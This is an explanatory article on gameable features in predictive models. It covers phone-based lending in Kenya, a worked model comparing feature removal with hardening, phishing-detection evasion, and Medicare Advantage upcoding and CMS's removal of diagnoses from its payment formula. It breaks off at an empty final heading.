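# Gameable features in predictive models: hardening the model or removing the feature

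## Proxies, gaming and the two responses to it

A gameable feature is an input to a predictive model that people can easily change to get a better decision without changing what the model is meant to predict. Such inputs occur wherever a model's output matters to the people or firms it scores, including in lending, school admissions, hiring, health insurance payments, web search and spam filtering. A designer can remove the input, or keep it and limit the damage that faking does.

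Phone-based lending shows how the problem arises. Many households in poorer countries have a mobile phone but no formal financial history, and the way people use their phones helps predict whether they repay. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) studied loans from a South American telecom company. They found that the fifth of borrowers ranked riskiest by their phone-based measure were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth ranked safest. For customers with thin financial histories, call records predicted default better than credit bureau data did. Commercial lenders use similar methods. In Business Today's *How Tala Uses Your Phone Details to Qualify You for Loans*, the Kenyan head of the lending app Tala mentions over 10,000 factors, such as the way an applicant lists phone contacts.

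Borrowers noticed that their behaviour affected their credit limits. M-Shwari, a phone-based savings and loan service, opened in Kenya in November 2012 and took in 2.8 billion shillings (about $32 million) of deposits in three months. McCaffrey, Obiero and colleagues (2013), who interviewed customers, suspected that much of this money came from people depositing and withdrawing to test how the service set limits. Users interviewed in 2014 for *Digital Credit*, by the research organisation CGAP, described repaying loans and immediately borrowing again, believing this would raise their limit. By 2019, according to MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible*, customers understood what raised a limit and tried to increase theirs by saving regularly, borrowing often and repaying early. Business owners had the most success. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren,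 Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) reports that several digital lenders restricted their lending after experiencing manipulation. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and it establishes that borrowers try to raise their scores but not how much lenders lose as a result.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A feature is an input that a model uses to make its prediction, such as the number of texts a person sends in a week. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but cannot observe that in advance, so it uses proxies, which are features that correlate with the outcome it wants to predict.

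Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use school admissions to illustrate the problem. The number of books in a child's home correlates highly with success at school, so in theory an admissions office should want to consider it. But books are cheap, and parents who knew that the number mattered could buy books that nobody reads. Gaming means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the outcome that the model should predict. It need not be dishonest or break any rule. Whether a feature is gameable depends on its manipulation cost, which is the money or effort a person needs to change the feature by a given amount, compared with what a better decision is worth to that person.

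The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) also gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Taken literally, the slogan is too strong, because gaming can remove a little of a proxy's value or nearly all of it. Whether the designer should drop the proxy depends largely on how much value is left.

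### Gaming, improvement and attack

People also respond to models in ways that are not gaming. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts a borrower who takes out more credit cards with a student who studies harder to get over an admission threshold. The extra cards may raise the borrower's credit score without making the borrower more likely to repay, whereas studying makes the student a better candidate.

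*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines this contrast by what a person's outcome would have been had they changed their features in response to the model. The response is improvement if the outcome would have been better, and gaming if the prediction would have changed but the outcome would not.

Applying the definition requires knowledge of causes, which the data may not supply. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Writing that code may make people better engineers, in which case applicants who do more of it to please the company are improving. But if good engineers simply tend to write more of it, the extra contributions are for show. The company would see the same correlation in its records either way. Intuition about causes can also be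 wrong. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would.

The Kenyan borrowers are a mixed case. Someone who starts saving every week to raise a loan limit may well become a safer borrower, but depositing and withdrawing the same money does not make a borrower safer.

The sender of spam or the author of malware wants a harmful item to pass as harmless, and this kind of gaming is called evasion. It differs from a borrower's gaming in how far the two sides' interests conflict. A spammer and the designer of a spam filter have no such shared interest as a lender and a sound borrower, who both want the loan to go through. Hardt and colleagues give shared interests as their reason for setting aside early models of the problem, which were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gained the other lost. When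 a good student gets into a good college, for example, both gain.

Even so, attackers are also limited by what they must give up to evade a model. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer whose message links to malware could get past a filter by deleting the link, but the message would no longer serve its purpose.

"Gaming" is the system operator's word. Miller and colleagues note that the label often carries a moral judgement, and that other scholars regard such behaviour as a legitimate way for people to exert some control over decisions about them. The definition here concerns only whether the outcome changes along with the feature, not whether the behaviour is legitimate.

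### The order of moves

Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game between the model's designer, whom they call Jury, and the person the model scores, whom they call Contestant.

1. The designer publishes a rule that accepts some inputs and rejects others.
2. The person, who knows the rule, chooses whether to change their features, and pays a cost that depends on where they started and where they end up.
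3. The designer applies the rule to the changed features.
4. The designer scores a success if the decision is the right one for the person's original features.

If the school asks for 100 books, a family with 50 will buy another 50 as long as they cost less than the place is worth to the family. A family that already has 100 buys none, and so does one for which the books would cost too much.

Step 4 distinguishes the game from ordinary machine learning, which assumes that the people a model is used on will resemble those in its training data. In the game, people change their features in response to the rule. The designer sees only the changed features, but the right decision depends on the original ones. Gaming therefore harms the designer only when it leads to a wrong decision. If a well-qualified applicant pads an application and gets in, the designer has lost nothing, although the applicant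 has spent effort or money on a result that was deserved anyway.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other then chooses its best response. Going first gives the designer an advantage, because a designer who can predict the response to each possible rule can pick the rule that works best after people respond. The usual models assume that people know the rule completely, which Podimata says they seldom do, and that the designer knows how much money or effort each change would take them. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, call the assumption about the designer unrealistic. They argue that it removes much of the difficulty posed by Goodhart's law, since the main problem in many real policy failures was that nobody knew how people would react.

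### Removal and hardening

Removal means leaving a feature out of the model, so that its weight is zero. People then have no reason to fake it, but the model also loses any true signal the feature carried. Hardening means keeping the feature while changing the model or the process around it so that gaming does less damage. A designer can harden a model by giving the feature a smaller weight, training the model on a forecast of how people will respond, or checking what applicants report.

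Secrecy is another form of hardening, and a common one. Lenders and search engines keep their rules secret and retrain their models when the predictions become less accurate. Hardt and colleagues do not think secrecy is a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy also conflicts with demands, some of them legal, that institutions explain automated decisions to the people they affect. The drawback of retraining is that the designer learns about each new trick after the model has already made wrong decisions.

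Removing a feature is appealing because it is easy to do and easy to defend. In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe that large institutions can rarely rebuild a model from scratch and instead make coarse adjustments, chiefly dropping the features that look manipulable and shrinking the weights on the others towards zero.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of their earlier paper, object that removal rests on a "dogmatic prior". A designer who drops the features judged unsafe and trains an ordinary model on the rest is acting as if people could fake the dropped features without limit and the retained ones not at all. People can change most behaviours at some cost, which varies by behaviour and by person. When Björkegren and colleagues (2026) estimated these costs for phone habits in Kenya, the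 cost for outgoing calls was about fourteen times that for sent texts, and some other habits were thousands of times more costly still.

If that is right, removal may discard a feature that would have stayed informative because few people would bother to fake it, and the features that remain can still be gamed, depending on how hard they are to fake. It may still make sense to remove a feature that is very easy to fake, and doing so is much simpler than estimating the difficulty of faking thousands of features. But the objection does imply that choosing between removal and hardening requires comparing the errors each produces after people have responded to the model.

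### A running example

A small model illustrates that comparison. It has a gameable feature, taken from Frankel and Kartik, and a second feature that nobody can fake, which the lender can use instead.

Let q be an applicant's true creditworthiness, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across applicants. The lender cannot see q, so it predicts q from two features. The first, x, might summarise phone habits. On clean data, collected when nobody had reason to game x, x equals q exactly. The second, z, might be a patchy but verified repayment record, and it equals q plus random noise of variance 1.

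The lender's score is b·x + w·z, where b and w are the weights on the two features. Once the score puts weight b on x, applicants respond, and the feature becomes

x = q + k·b·g

Here k is how gameable the feature is for people in general, and g is the individual applicant's gaming ability, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to q. A negative g means the applicant inflates x by less than the average person. Everyone may inflate x to some degree, but only the differences between people do harm, because the lender can subtract the inflation common to all.

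Frankel and Kartik explain why the response grows with b. Suppose each further unit of inflation takes a person more effort than the last, while each unit adds the same amount, b, to the score. The person stops when the effort of one more unit would equal the gain. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the person's inflation.

Substituting x and z into the score and comparing it with q gives the mean squared error after gaming, or post-manipulation error:

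error = (1 − b − w)² + k²b⁴ + w²

The term (1 − b − w)² is the error from responding too little or too much to creditworthiness. If b and w add up to 1, a one-unit difference in q moves the score by one unit and the term is zero. If they add up to less, the score understates the real differences between applicants.

Gaming contributes k²b⁴. The weight b appears to the fourth power because a larger b both gives people more reason to inflate x and passes more of that inflation on to the score. The inflation in the score is therefore k·b²·g, and squaring it gives the term. The last term, w², comes from the noise in z, which enters the score in proportion to the weight on z.

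Suppose k = 1 and a lender fits a naive model, one fitted to clean data as if people would not respond to it. On clean data x is a perfect predictor and z adds only noise, so the fit gives b = 1 and w = 0, with an error of 0. Once the lender uses the model, x becomes q + g. An applicant one unit above average in creditworthiness who games one unit less than average now scores 0, and so does an applicant one unit below average who games one unit more, so the lender cannot tell them apart. The error rises from 0 to 1, the same as if the lender had ignored both features and given every applicant the average score.

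## What a model loses when a feature is removed

The lender in the running example could respond to gaming by dropping x and scoring applicants on their repayment record, z, alone. With b = 0, the error becomes (1 − w)² + w², which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0.5. If the repayment record were less noisy, with a noise variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the best weight on z would be about 0.91 and the error would be about 0.09.

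On clean data, x predicts creditworthiness perfectly in both cases, but the model loses over five times as much in one case as in the other when x is removed. The loss depends on how much of the signal in x the lender can recover from the remaining features, and the correlation between x and creditworthiness is a poor guide to that.

Correlation can also overstate or understate what a model loses when a feature is removed. The noisier version of z has a correlation of 0.71 with creditworthiness, but a lender with clean data on x could drop z without losing accuracy. A feature with no correlation can still be valuable. Suppose z is noisy because some branches record repayments too generously and others too harshly, and the lender has a feature n that measures this bias exactly. On its own, n is useless for predicting creditworthiness. But z − n equals q, so a lender without x could predict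 perfectly from z and n, and dropping n would raise the error from 0 to 0.5.

### The formula for linear models

For linear models, Kaur and colleagues give the predictive loss from removal as

L = θ_R′ Σ_(R|S) θ_R

Here R is the set of removed features and S is the set of retained ones. θ_R is the column of weights that the removed features have in the best linear model using all the features, fitted to clean data. The prime turns that column into a row, so that the product is a single number. Σ_(R|S) is the variance that the removed features keep once the retained ones are known, or more exactly a matrix of the variances and covariances left over after the best linear prediction of R from S. It equals

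Σ_(R|S) = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

where Σ_RR holds the variances and covariances of the removed features, Σ_SS those of the retained features, and Σ_RS and Σ_SR the covariances between the two sets. The subtracted term is the part of the removed features that the retained ones can predict.

If the designer removes only one feature, L is the feature's squared weight times its leftover variance. L is therefore small if the feature has little weight in the full model, or if the other features nearly determine it. In the running example, x has a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, its covariance with z is 1, and z has a variance of 2. The leftover variance is 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5, so L is 0.5, as before. With the better repayment record, L is 1 − 1²/1.1, or about 0.09.

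The losses from removing features separately do not sum to the loss from removing them together. With the better record, the loss is 0.09 from dropping x and zero from dropping z, but 1 from dropping both. A designer who tests features one at a time and then removes all that seemed dispensable can lose far more than expected.

The formula covers only linear models, but the idea applies to other models too. *MinShap* (2026), a paper on redundant features, uses the fact that the lowest squared error any model can reach with a given set of features is the average variance of the outcome once those features are known. The loss from removing features is the increase in that average variance, which is zero if the removed features add no information about the outcome beyond what the remaining ones provide.

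### The counterpart for yes-or-no outcomes

Models that predict whether something will happen, such as repayment, are usually judged by log loss. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, so a confident wrong forecast has a very high loss. In base 2, log loss is measured in bits, and a 50% forecast always has a log loss of 1 bit.

The lowest average log loss that any model can reach is the conditional entropy of the outcome, written H(Y | features), which measures the uncertainty left once the features are known. If a model keeps Z and loses X, its best achievable log loss rises by

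I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Removing a feature X increases the expected log loss of the best possible classifier by the conditional mutual information between X and the outcome Y, given the remaining features Z. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) notes that this quantity is never negative and is zero only if X and Y are independent once Z is known. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves the same relation for adding a feature, which reduces the expected log loss by exactly this amount.

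The table below gives an invented case with 100 loan applicants, half of whom would repay. The last two rows merge the groups that the lender can no longer tell apart after removing phone habits.

| Repayment record | Phone habits | Applicants | Would repay | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 40 | 36 | 0.47 |
| Good | Weak | 10 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Poor | Strong | 10 | 6 | 0.97 |
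| Poor | Weak | 40 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Good | Removed | 50 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Poor | Removed | 50 | 10 | 0.72 |

The average uncertainty is 0.57 bits with both features and 0.72 without phone habits, so removing phone habits raises it by 0.15 bits. Phone habits look much more valuable on their own. Of the 50 applicants with strong habits, 42 would repay, compared with 8 of the 50 with weak habits, so using only this feature would cut the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.63. Most of that 0.37-bit reduction comes from information that the repayment record also provides.

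Rankings of features often rely on such stand-alone scores. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, ranks features by "information value", which measures how well each one separates defaulters from other borrowers by itself. The growth rate of a firm's average bank balance scored 0.484. The highest-scoring feature from the application form was how long the business had operated, at 0.213. A lender cannot tell from these scores what it would lose by dropping either feature. It has to refit the model without that feature, as the study did for whole groups of features.

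### Three comparisons

Removal can look like a good or bad idea depending on what it is compared with. The running example with k = 1 gives these errors.

| Alternative to removal | Error of the alternative | Error after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Naive model on clean data | 0 | 0.5 |
| Naive model after gaming | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best hardened model after gaming | 0.5 or less | 0.5 |

The error after removal is the same in every row because nobody can fake z.

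Removing the feature replaces a perfect model with a mediocre one on clean data, but it halves the naive model's error after gaming. That benefit depends on the amount of gaming, k. The naive model's error after gaming is k², so even the naive model does better than removal unless k is above about 0.71.

But the lender can also give x a weight other than 0 or 1, so removal should be compared with the best hardened model. Setting b to 0 is equivalent to removing x, so the best hardened model does at least as well as removal, with an error of at most 0.5. This guarantee applies only if the lender knows how people will respond. A lender who badly underestimates k could choose weights that do worse than removal.

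Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) separate the same considerations for log loss in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They divide the later loss of a model fitted before people respond into three parts: randomness that no model could predict, information missing from the features, and "transfer error", which arises because gaming has changed the relation between the features and the outcome. Removing gameable features reduces transfer error but increases the missing information. They also point out that a feature may remain informative after people have gamed it, so it may still be useful in a model that allows for gaming.

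If the retained features cannot be gamed, the predictive loss L is also the most that hardening can gain over removal, because no hardened model can do better after gaming than the best model does on clean data. This limit is 0.5 in the running example and 0.09 with the better repayment record. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves a similar limit for auditing: the welfare gain from checking people's claims cannot exceed the informational value of the features they could fake. So if L is small, a designer can remove the feature without first estimating how much people would game it.

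### What ablation tests leave out

Researchers usually measure a feature's value with an ablation test, training a model with and without the feature and comparing the two versions on held-out data. *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit-risk assessment, found that adding a loan's interest rate, instalment and risk grade to 15 other features raised the AUC from 0.6985 to 0.7198. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) found a gain of 0.013 from features such as phone characteristics and online shopping habits, though on synthetic data.

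Neither test measures the effect of gaming, because the people in the held-out data could not respond to the models under test. At best, an ablation test compares the model without the feature to the naive model on clean data. Feature-importance scores have the same limitation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats many of these scores as different ways of simulating a feature's removal, but the simulation uses a fixed dataset in which nobody reacts to the change.

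The same caution applies to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a much larger study of welfare targeting. It uses household surveys from 34 countries, which have 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to design cash transfers based on characteristics that real programmes can observe, such as housing materials. The researchers estimate that cutting extreme poverty to 1% in every country with these transfers would cost $211 billion a year. If the transfers depended only on where a household lives, which would leave less scope for gaming, the cost would be 45% higher. That 45% does not include the cost of leaving out income, which the researchers had already excluded as too hard to verify. Both estimates rest on survey answers rather than on how households would behave once money depended on their answers. If many households gamed the detailed rule, its advantage over the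 geographic one would be smaller.

An ablation test can also mislead when its data were collected under an old rule. Suppose the lender uses the naive model for a year and then runs the test on that year's records. Applicants have been inflating x in response to its weight of 1, so in the records x equals q + g and is as noisy as z. The best fit now gives each feature a weight of one third, with an error of 0.33. Dropping x raises the error to 0.5, a loss of 0.17, which is a third of the loss on clean data. The lender might conclude that x is hardly worth keeping, although much of the noise in x is a response to the old weight and would shrink if the lender reduced that weight.

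This is why Kaur and colleagues assume that the designer has clean data. But many institutions have records only from years when their rule was already in force.

### Who bears the loss

An average loss can hide large losses for particular people. Suppose the lender in the table of 100 applicants approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. With both features, it approves everyone with strong phone habits and makes the right decision in 84 cases. Without the phone-habits feature, it approves everyone with a good repayment record and makes the right decision in 80.

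That is a small drop in accuracy, but all ten applicants with a poor record and strong phone habits now lose their loans, including six who would have repaid. Ten others, with a good record and weak habits, now get loans, and six of them will default. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti likewise say that discarding a fakeable feature harms the honest applicants it would have served. In lending, these include people with little formal credit history, whose reliability may be visible only in how they use their phones. Under purely geographic welfare targeting, a very poor household in a fairly prosperous district gets no more than its neighbours.

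### Gaming moves to the features that remain

Removing a feature also changes the weights on the others. Kaur and colleagues give the refitted weights as

new θ_S = old θ_S + Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR θ_R

The added term is the part of the removed features' contribution that the retained features can take over. In the running example, the weight on z rises from 0 to 0.5. The features that best replace a removed feature usually gain weight, which makes them more attractive to game. A retained feature that is unrelated to the removed ones keeps its old weight, and one that is negatively related to their contribution can lose some.

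If z can be faked after all, as easily as x, then at a weight of 0.5 gaming adds 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, to the error, which brings the error after removal to 0.56. The lender could not have found this weakness in its old records, because z had no weight in the naive model and so nobody had a reason to fake it.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, found a much stronger effect in fraud detection. They used a standard set of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. Some of the websites were phishing sites, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords and other details. An attacker can change some features, such as the form of a site's links, within a day, while others, such as the age of its domain, take weeks or months to build up. The researchers scored each change by the effort it takes, with 1 unit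 for something an attacker could do in a day, and calculated the least effort each detected phishing site would need to pass as legitimate.

Cutting the 30 features to 8, mainly those that are slow to change, lowered the best model's accuracy from 96.5% to 90.4%, but the median cost of evasion stayed at 2 units. The reduced set still contained one feature with a low cost to change, the state of the site's security certificate, and in 99% of cases the lowest-cost evasion began by changing it. With all 30 features, the most common starting point accounted for 44% of cases.

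The reduced set did help under the stricter assumption that attackers lacked the time to make the slow features look fully legitimate. Between 17% and 19% of the phishing sites then had no way to evade the three tree-based models, compared with none when those models used all 30 features. Logistic regression, a simpler model, gained nothing. The data are old and the researchers themselves decided how hard each feature was to change, so the exact figures may not carry over to current phishing. But the mechanism does not depend on those figures. As long as one influential feature is easy to change, attackers can use it, and removing the others lowers accuracy without making evasion much harder.

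## Institutions that removed a gamed input, and what followed

The US government has removed gamed inputs from the formula that sets its payments to Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover about 35 million people. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a fixed sum for each member, instead of paying doctors and hospitals for each service as it does in traditional Medicare. The sum will average $16,242 in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

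### How diagnoses raise payments

Sick people cost more to treat, so a flat payment would reward insurers for avoiding them. The government therefore multiplies the payment by a risk score. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses the records of people in traditional Medicare to estimate how their diagnoses and other characteristics relate to their spending, according to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*. Each group of related diagnoses receives a weight, and a person's score is the sum of the weights that apply to them. CMS scales the scores so that the average in traditional Medicare is 1.

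Suppose an insurer receives $12,000 a year for a member with a score of 1, and diabetes has a weight of 0.2 (both figures are invented). Recording diabetes for that member raises the next year's payment by $2,400.

Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to raise the payment. Kaur and colleagues mention, for example, that insurers pay contractors to search patients' charts for additional diagnoses. MedPAC prefers the neutral term "coding intensity" because insurers may record more diagnoses for several reasons. Some submit fraudulent diagnoses, but some document their members' illnesses more fully than doctors in traditional Medicare do.

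Even an accurate diagnosis can raise an insurer's payment too much. If doctors in traditional Medicare record a condition mainly when it is serious, its weight will reflect the cost of serious cases. An insurer that records every mild case is then paid at that same weight for each one. The extra diagnosis raises the score without changing what the patient will cost, so it counts as gaming even if it is accurate. In terms of the running example, CMS uses a naive model, with traditional Medicare records as its clean data.

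MedPAC estimates that the government will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributes $22 billion of this to coding intensity. A larger part, $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, which occurs when people whose scores overpredict their spending are more likely to join than people whose scores underpredict it. (The two add up to slightly more than the total because MedPAC thinks Medicare Advantage would otherwise cost $3 billion less.)

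A year earlier, MedPAC had projected that coding would cost $40 billion in 2025. Only part of the drop since then is a real saving. In the same projection, MedPAC put the total extra payment for 2025, from all causes, at 20%. Its staff now estimate 17% for 2025 and 14% for 2026, according to Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026). Half of the apparent fall from 20% to 14% is therefore a correction to the 2025 estimate.

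Insurers dispute these estimates. *MedPAC – with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the trade group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at 1.5% to 2%, compared with MedPAC's projection of 10% for 2026. The dispute is mostly about the size of the effect. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* notes that few people contest its direction.

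### Why a flat cut was not enough

The law requires CMS to reduce all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset coding, and CMS has never chosen a larger cut. The lender in the running example makes the same correction when it subtracts the inflation common to all applicants. The cut does not correct for differences in coding between insurers, which are large.

Kronick, Chua and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* that more intensive coding raised the average member's risk score by 0.19 in 2021, from 1.07 to 1.26. It added 0.28 at UnitedHealth Group, while Kaiser Permanente coded only slightly more intensely than traditional Medicare. Fortune's *Medicare Advantage's diagnosing tactics made insurers like UnitedHealthGroup $33 billion richer* (2025) reports that UnitedHealth received $13.9 billion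 of the extra revenue. Kronick told the magazine that an insurer's success depends largely on how aggressively it codes rather than on whether it provides good care efficiently.

According to MedPAC, 16% of members in 2024 were in plans whose coding intensity was below the 5.9% cut, so the cut took more from those plans than their coding had added. Eight other organisations had average coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare, so they kept most of the gain from their coding. Removing a diagnosis from the formula instead takes the most money from the insurers that record it most often.

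### The 2024 revision

CMS phased in a revised formula, V28, over three years starting in 2024. Its experts had reviewed the conditions that insurers recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. One of the agency's principles is to exclude diagnoses that are especially open to discretionary or inappropriate coding, or that do not credibly predict cost. CMS (2023) said it had also removed or reclassified such codes in earlier updates to avoid wasteful spending.

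McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement* lists three condition groups that CMS removed on these grounds: protein-calorie malnutrition, angina, and narrowed limb arteries that cause pain when walking. The number of diagnosis codes that could raise a payment fell by about a fifth, from 9,797 to 7,770. But the number of condition groups rose from 86 to 115 because CMS also split existing groups and created new ones.

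CMS kept diabetes and heart failure in the formula but gave all three diabetes groups the same weight, and did the same for three heart failure groups. This in effect removed the information about severity. An insurer still gains by recording diabetes in a member who had no such diagnosis, but no longer gains by changing "diabetes" to "diabetes with complications". If complicated diabetes costs more to treat, CMS now pays too little for patients who have it and too much for other diabetics.

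### What happened to payments

In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk model implementation*, MedPAC analyst Johnson (2026) calculated insurers' 2024 risk scores under both the old formula and the new one, V28. Scores were 18% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare under the old formula and 9% higher under the new one. The new formula saved about $10 billion that year, although it counted for only a third of the payment.

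The table gives Johnson's results for organisations that coded more intensely than traditional Medicare under the old formula.

| Coding intensity under the old formula | Share of members | Change under the new formula (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5–10% | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10–15% | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15–20% | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 20–25% | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| Over 25% | 1.5% | −23.3 |

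The revision reduced the differences between insurers but did not eliminate them. The insurers that coded most heavily lost the most. In each band between 10% and 25%, where most members are, the revision removed roughly half of the excess. It also affected insurers that had not coded aggressively. Those in the lowest band lost 7.9 points, which left their members' scores below those of similar people in traditional Medicare even before the flat cut.

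Johnson also examined the ten conditions that contributed most to the coding gap. The codes that CMS removed accounted for 30% of the difference in coding rates for those conditions. The other 70% came from codes that CMS kept, mainly those for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and severe obesity. More than half of the original difference came from 29 codes.

These results mostly show what the new formula would pay for insurers' old coding practices. The 2024 scores used diagnoses from 2023, and CMS did not finalise the formula until the end of March that year, so insurers had little time to change what they recorded. Johnson warns that coding intensity may change as they adapt. They could focus more on the conditions that still raise payments, as the attackers in the phishing study focused on the features that remained.

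### Accuracy and objections

CMS said that its updates, taken together, improved the formula's ability to predict costs. CMS regrouped the diagnoses at the same time as it removed conditions, so this does not show that the removal improved accuracy. Better grouping could have offset any accuracy lost by removing conditions.

Kaur and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Sherri Rose, which found that a payment formula with fewer variables can keep much of the predictive performance of a richer one. This is plausible because a patient with one serious illness often has others that also predict high spending.

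*A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas* tested formulas on a sample of 6.6 million people with private insurance. Its new formula excluded vague and gameable diagnoses, yet predicted spending better than the formula the government uses for the individual insurance market. But the new formula used much more detailed information, so the comparison does not rule out that the exclusions reduced accuracy. Another detailed model in the study became less accurate for people with rare diagnoses after the researchers simplified it and restricted it to limit bad incentives.

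In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Kronick and colleagues assessed a larger removal, which would exclude the ten diagnosis groups that insurers code most intensely compared with traditional Medicare. According to AIS Health's *New Studies on Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity Seek to Level the Playing Field* (2025), the researchers suggest that this would cut overpayments by billions of dollars and put the private and traditional programmes on a more equal footing. Another study covered in the article proposes keeping the diagnoses and cutting each insurer's scores according to how much it upcodes. Kaur and colleagues found in a simulation that excluding the ten groups gave larger errors than a formula that kept many of them with smaller weights.

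The case for excluding a diagnosis is weaker for common, expensive illnesses. If the formula paid nothing extra for heart failure, insurers would have a reason to avoid people who have it. MedPAC lists several possible causes of favourable selection, including health differences that risk scores miss, and removing a predictive diagnosis adds to those differences. Since MedPAC attributes more than twice as much overspending to selection as to coding, removing a diagnosis could reduce upcoding and still not save money.

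Doctors raised concerns of this kind about the 2024 revision. The American College of Cardiology warned of unintended consequences for patients with diabetes, heart failure, angina and narrowed limb arteries, according to ACC's *CMS Finalizes 2024 Medicare Advantage Rates and Policies* (2023). CMS kept the changes but phased them in. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supports the revision, described the insurance industry's opposition as "intense". So far, insurers as a whole have not had to cut members' benefits. The rebates that pay for extras such as eye care reached a record in 2026, when the new formula was fully in force, because insurers adjusted the bids they submit to the government.

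Removing a diagnosis from the payment model may also weaken the incentive to look for the illness. The closest evidence comes from the opposite change, when dementia began to count towards payments in 2019. *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment* found that new diagnoses then rose in Medicare Advantage while they continued to fall in traditional Medicare. The study could not distinguish better detection of real cases from upcoding, and its data ended in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care. Medicare Advantage had previously diagnosed dementia less often than traditional Medicare, so at least some of the additional diagnoses may have been overdue.

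### Diagnoses found only by chart review

In April 2026, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) introduced a narrower kind of removal. Insurers can add diagnoses to a member's record after reviewing the member's charts. Some of these additions are "unlinked", meaning the insurer does not identify the visit or service that produced the diagnosis. From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses that appear only in unlinked chart reviews.

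Insurers submitted 88.8 million such records in 2023. CMS tried to match them to visits using basic details, such as the patient, the provider and dates up to three days apart, and found no match for about 85%. The agency concluded that most of the records should either have been linked to a visit or reported as one.

This rule removes a way of reporting a diagnosis, but the diagnosis still counts if an insurer can link it to a service, so the rule works much like a check on insurers' claims. The formula's weights do not need to change, because CMS fits them to data from traditional Medicare, which has no comparable records. Excluding unlinked reviews makes insurers' data more like the data used to fit the weights.

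Most organisations that commented on the proposal opposed a blanket exclusion. They argued that patients with a genuine chronic illness might not have a recorded visit for it every year, and that insurers sometimes cannot link a diagnosis to a visit for technical reasons. CMS replied that insurers must already report every service they provide, including those that do not produce a bill. It made an exception for people who switch from one Medicare Advantage insurer to another, since the new insurer may not have access to the earlier visit records.

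In Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments*, the researcher David Meyers says that UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana use chart reviews heavily, while most smaller insurers hardly use them. This is evidence against some commenters' claim that the rule would hit smaller insurers especially hard.

CMS initially estimated that the exclusion would reduce payments by 1.53%, or $7.12 billion, according to JD Supra's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies*. That estimate predates the exception for people who switch insurers and was based on a new version of the risk formula, which CMS (2026) decided not to adopt for 2027.

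The eventual saving also depends on how insurers respond. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, expects them to capture many of the same diagnoses by other means, which would offset at least part of the saving. These methods could also be wasteful. For example, an appointment arranged mainly to document an old diagnosis takes up a doctor's time and may do little for the patient.

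### Cover letters after language models

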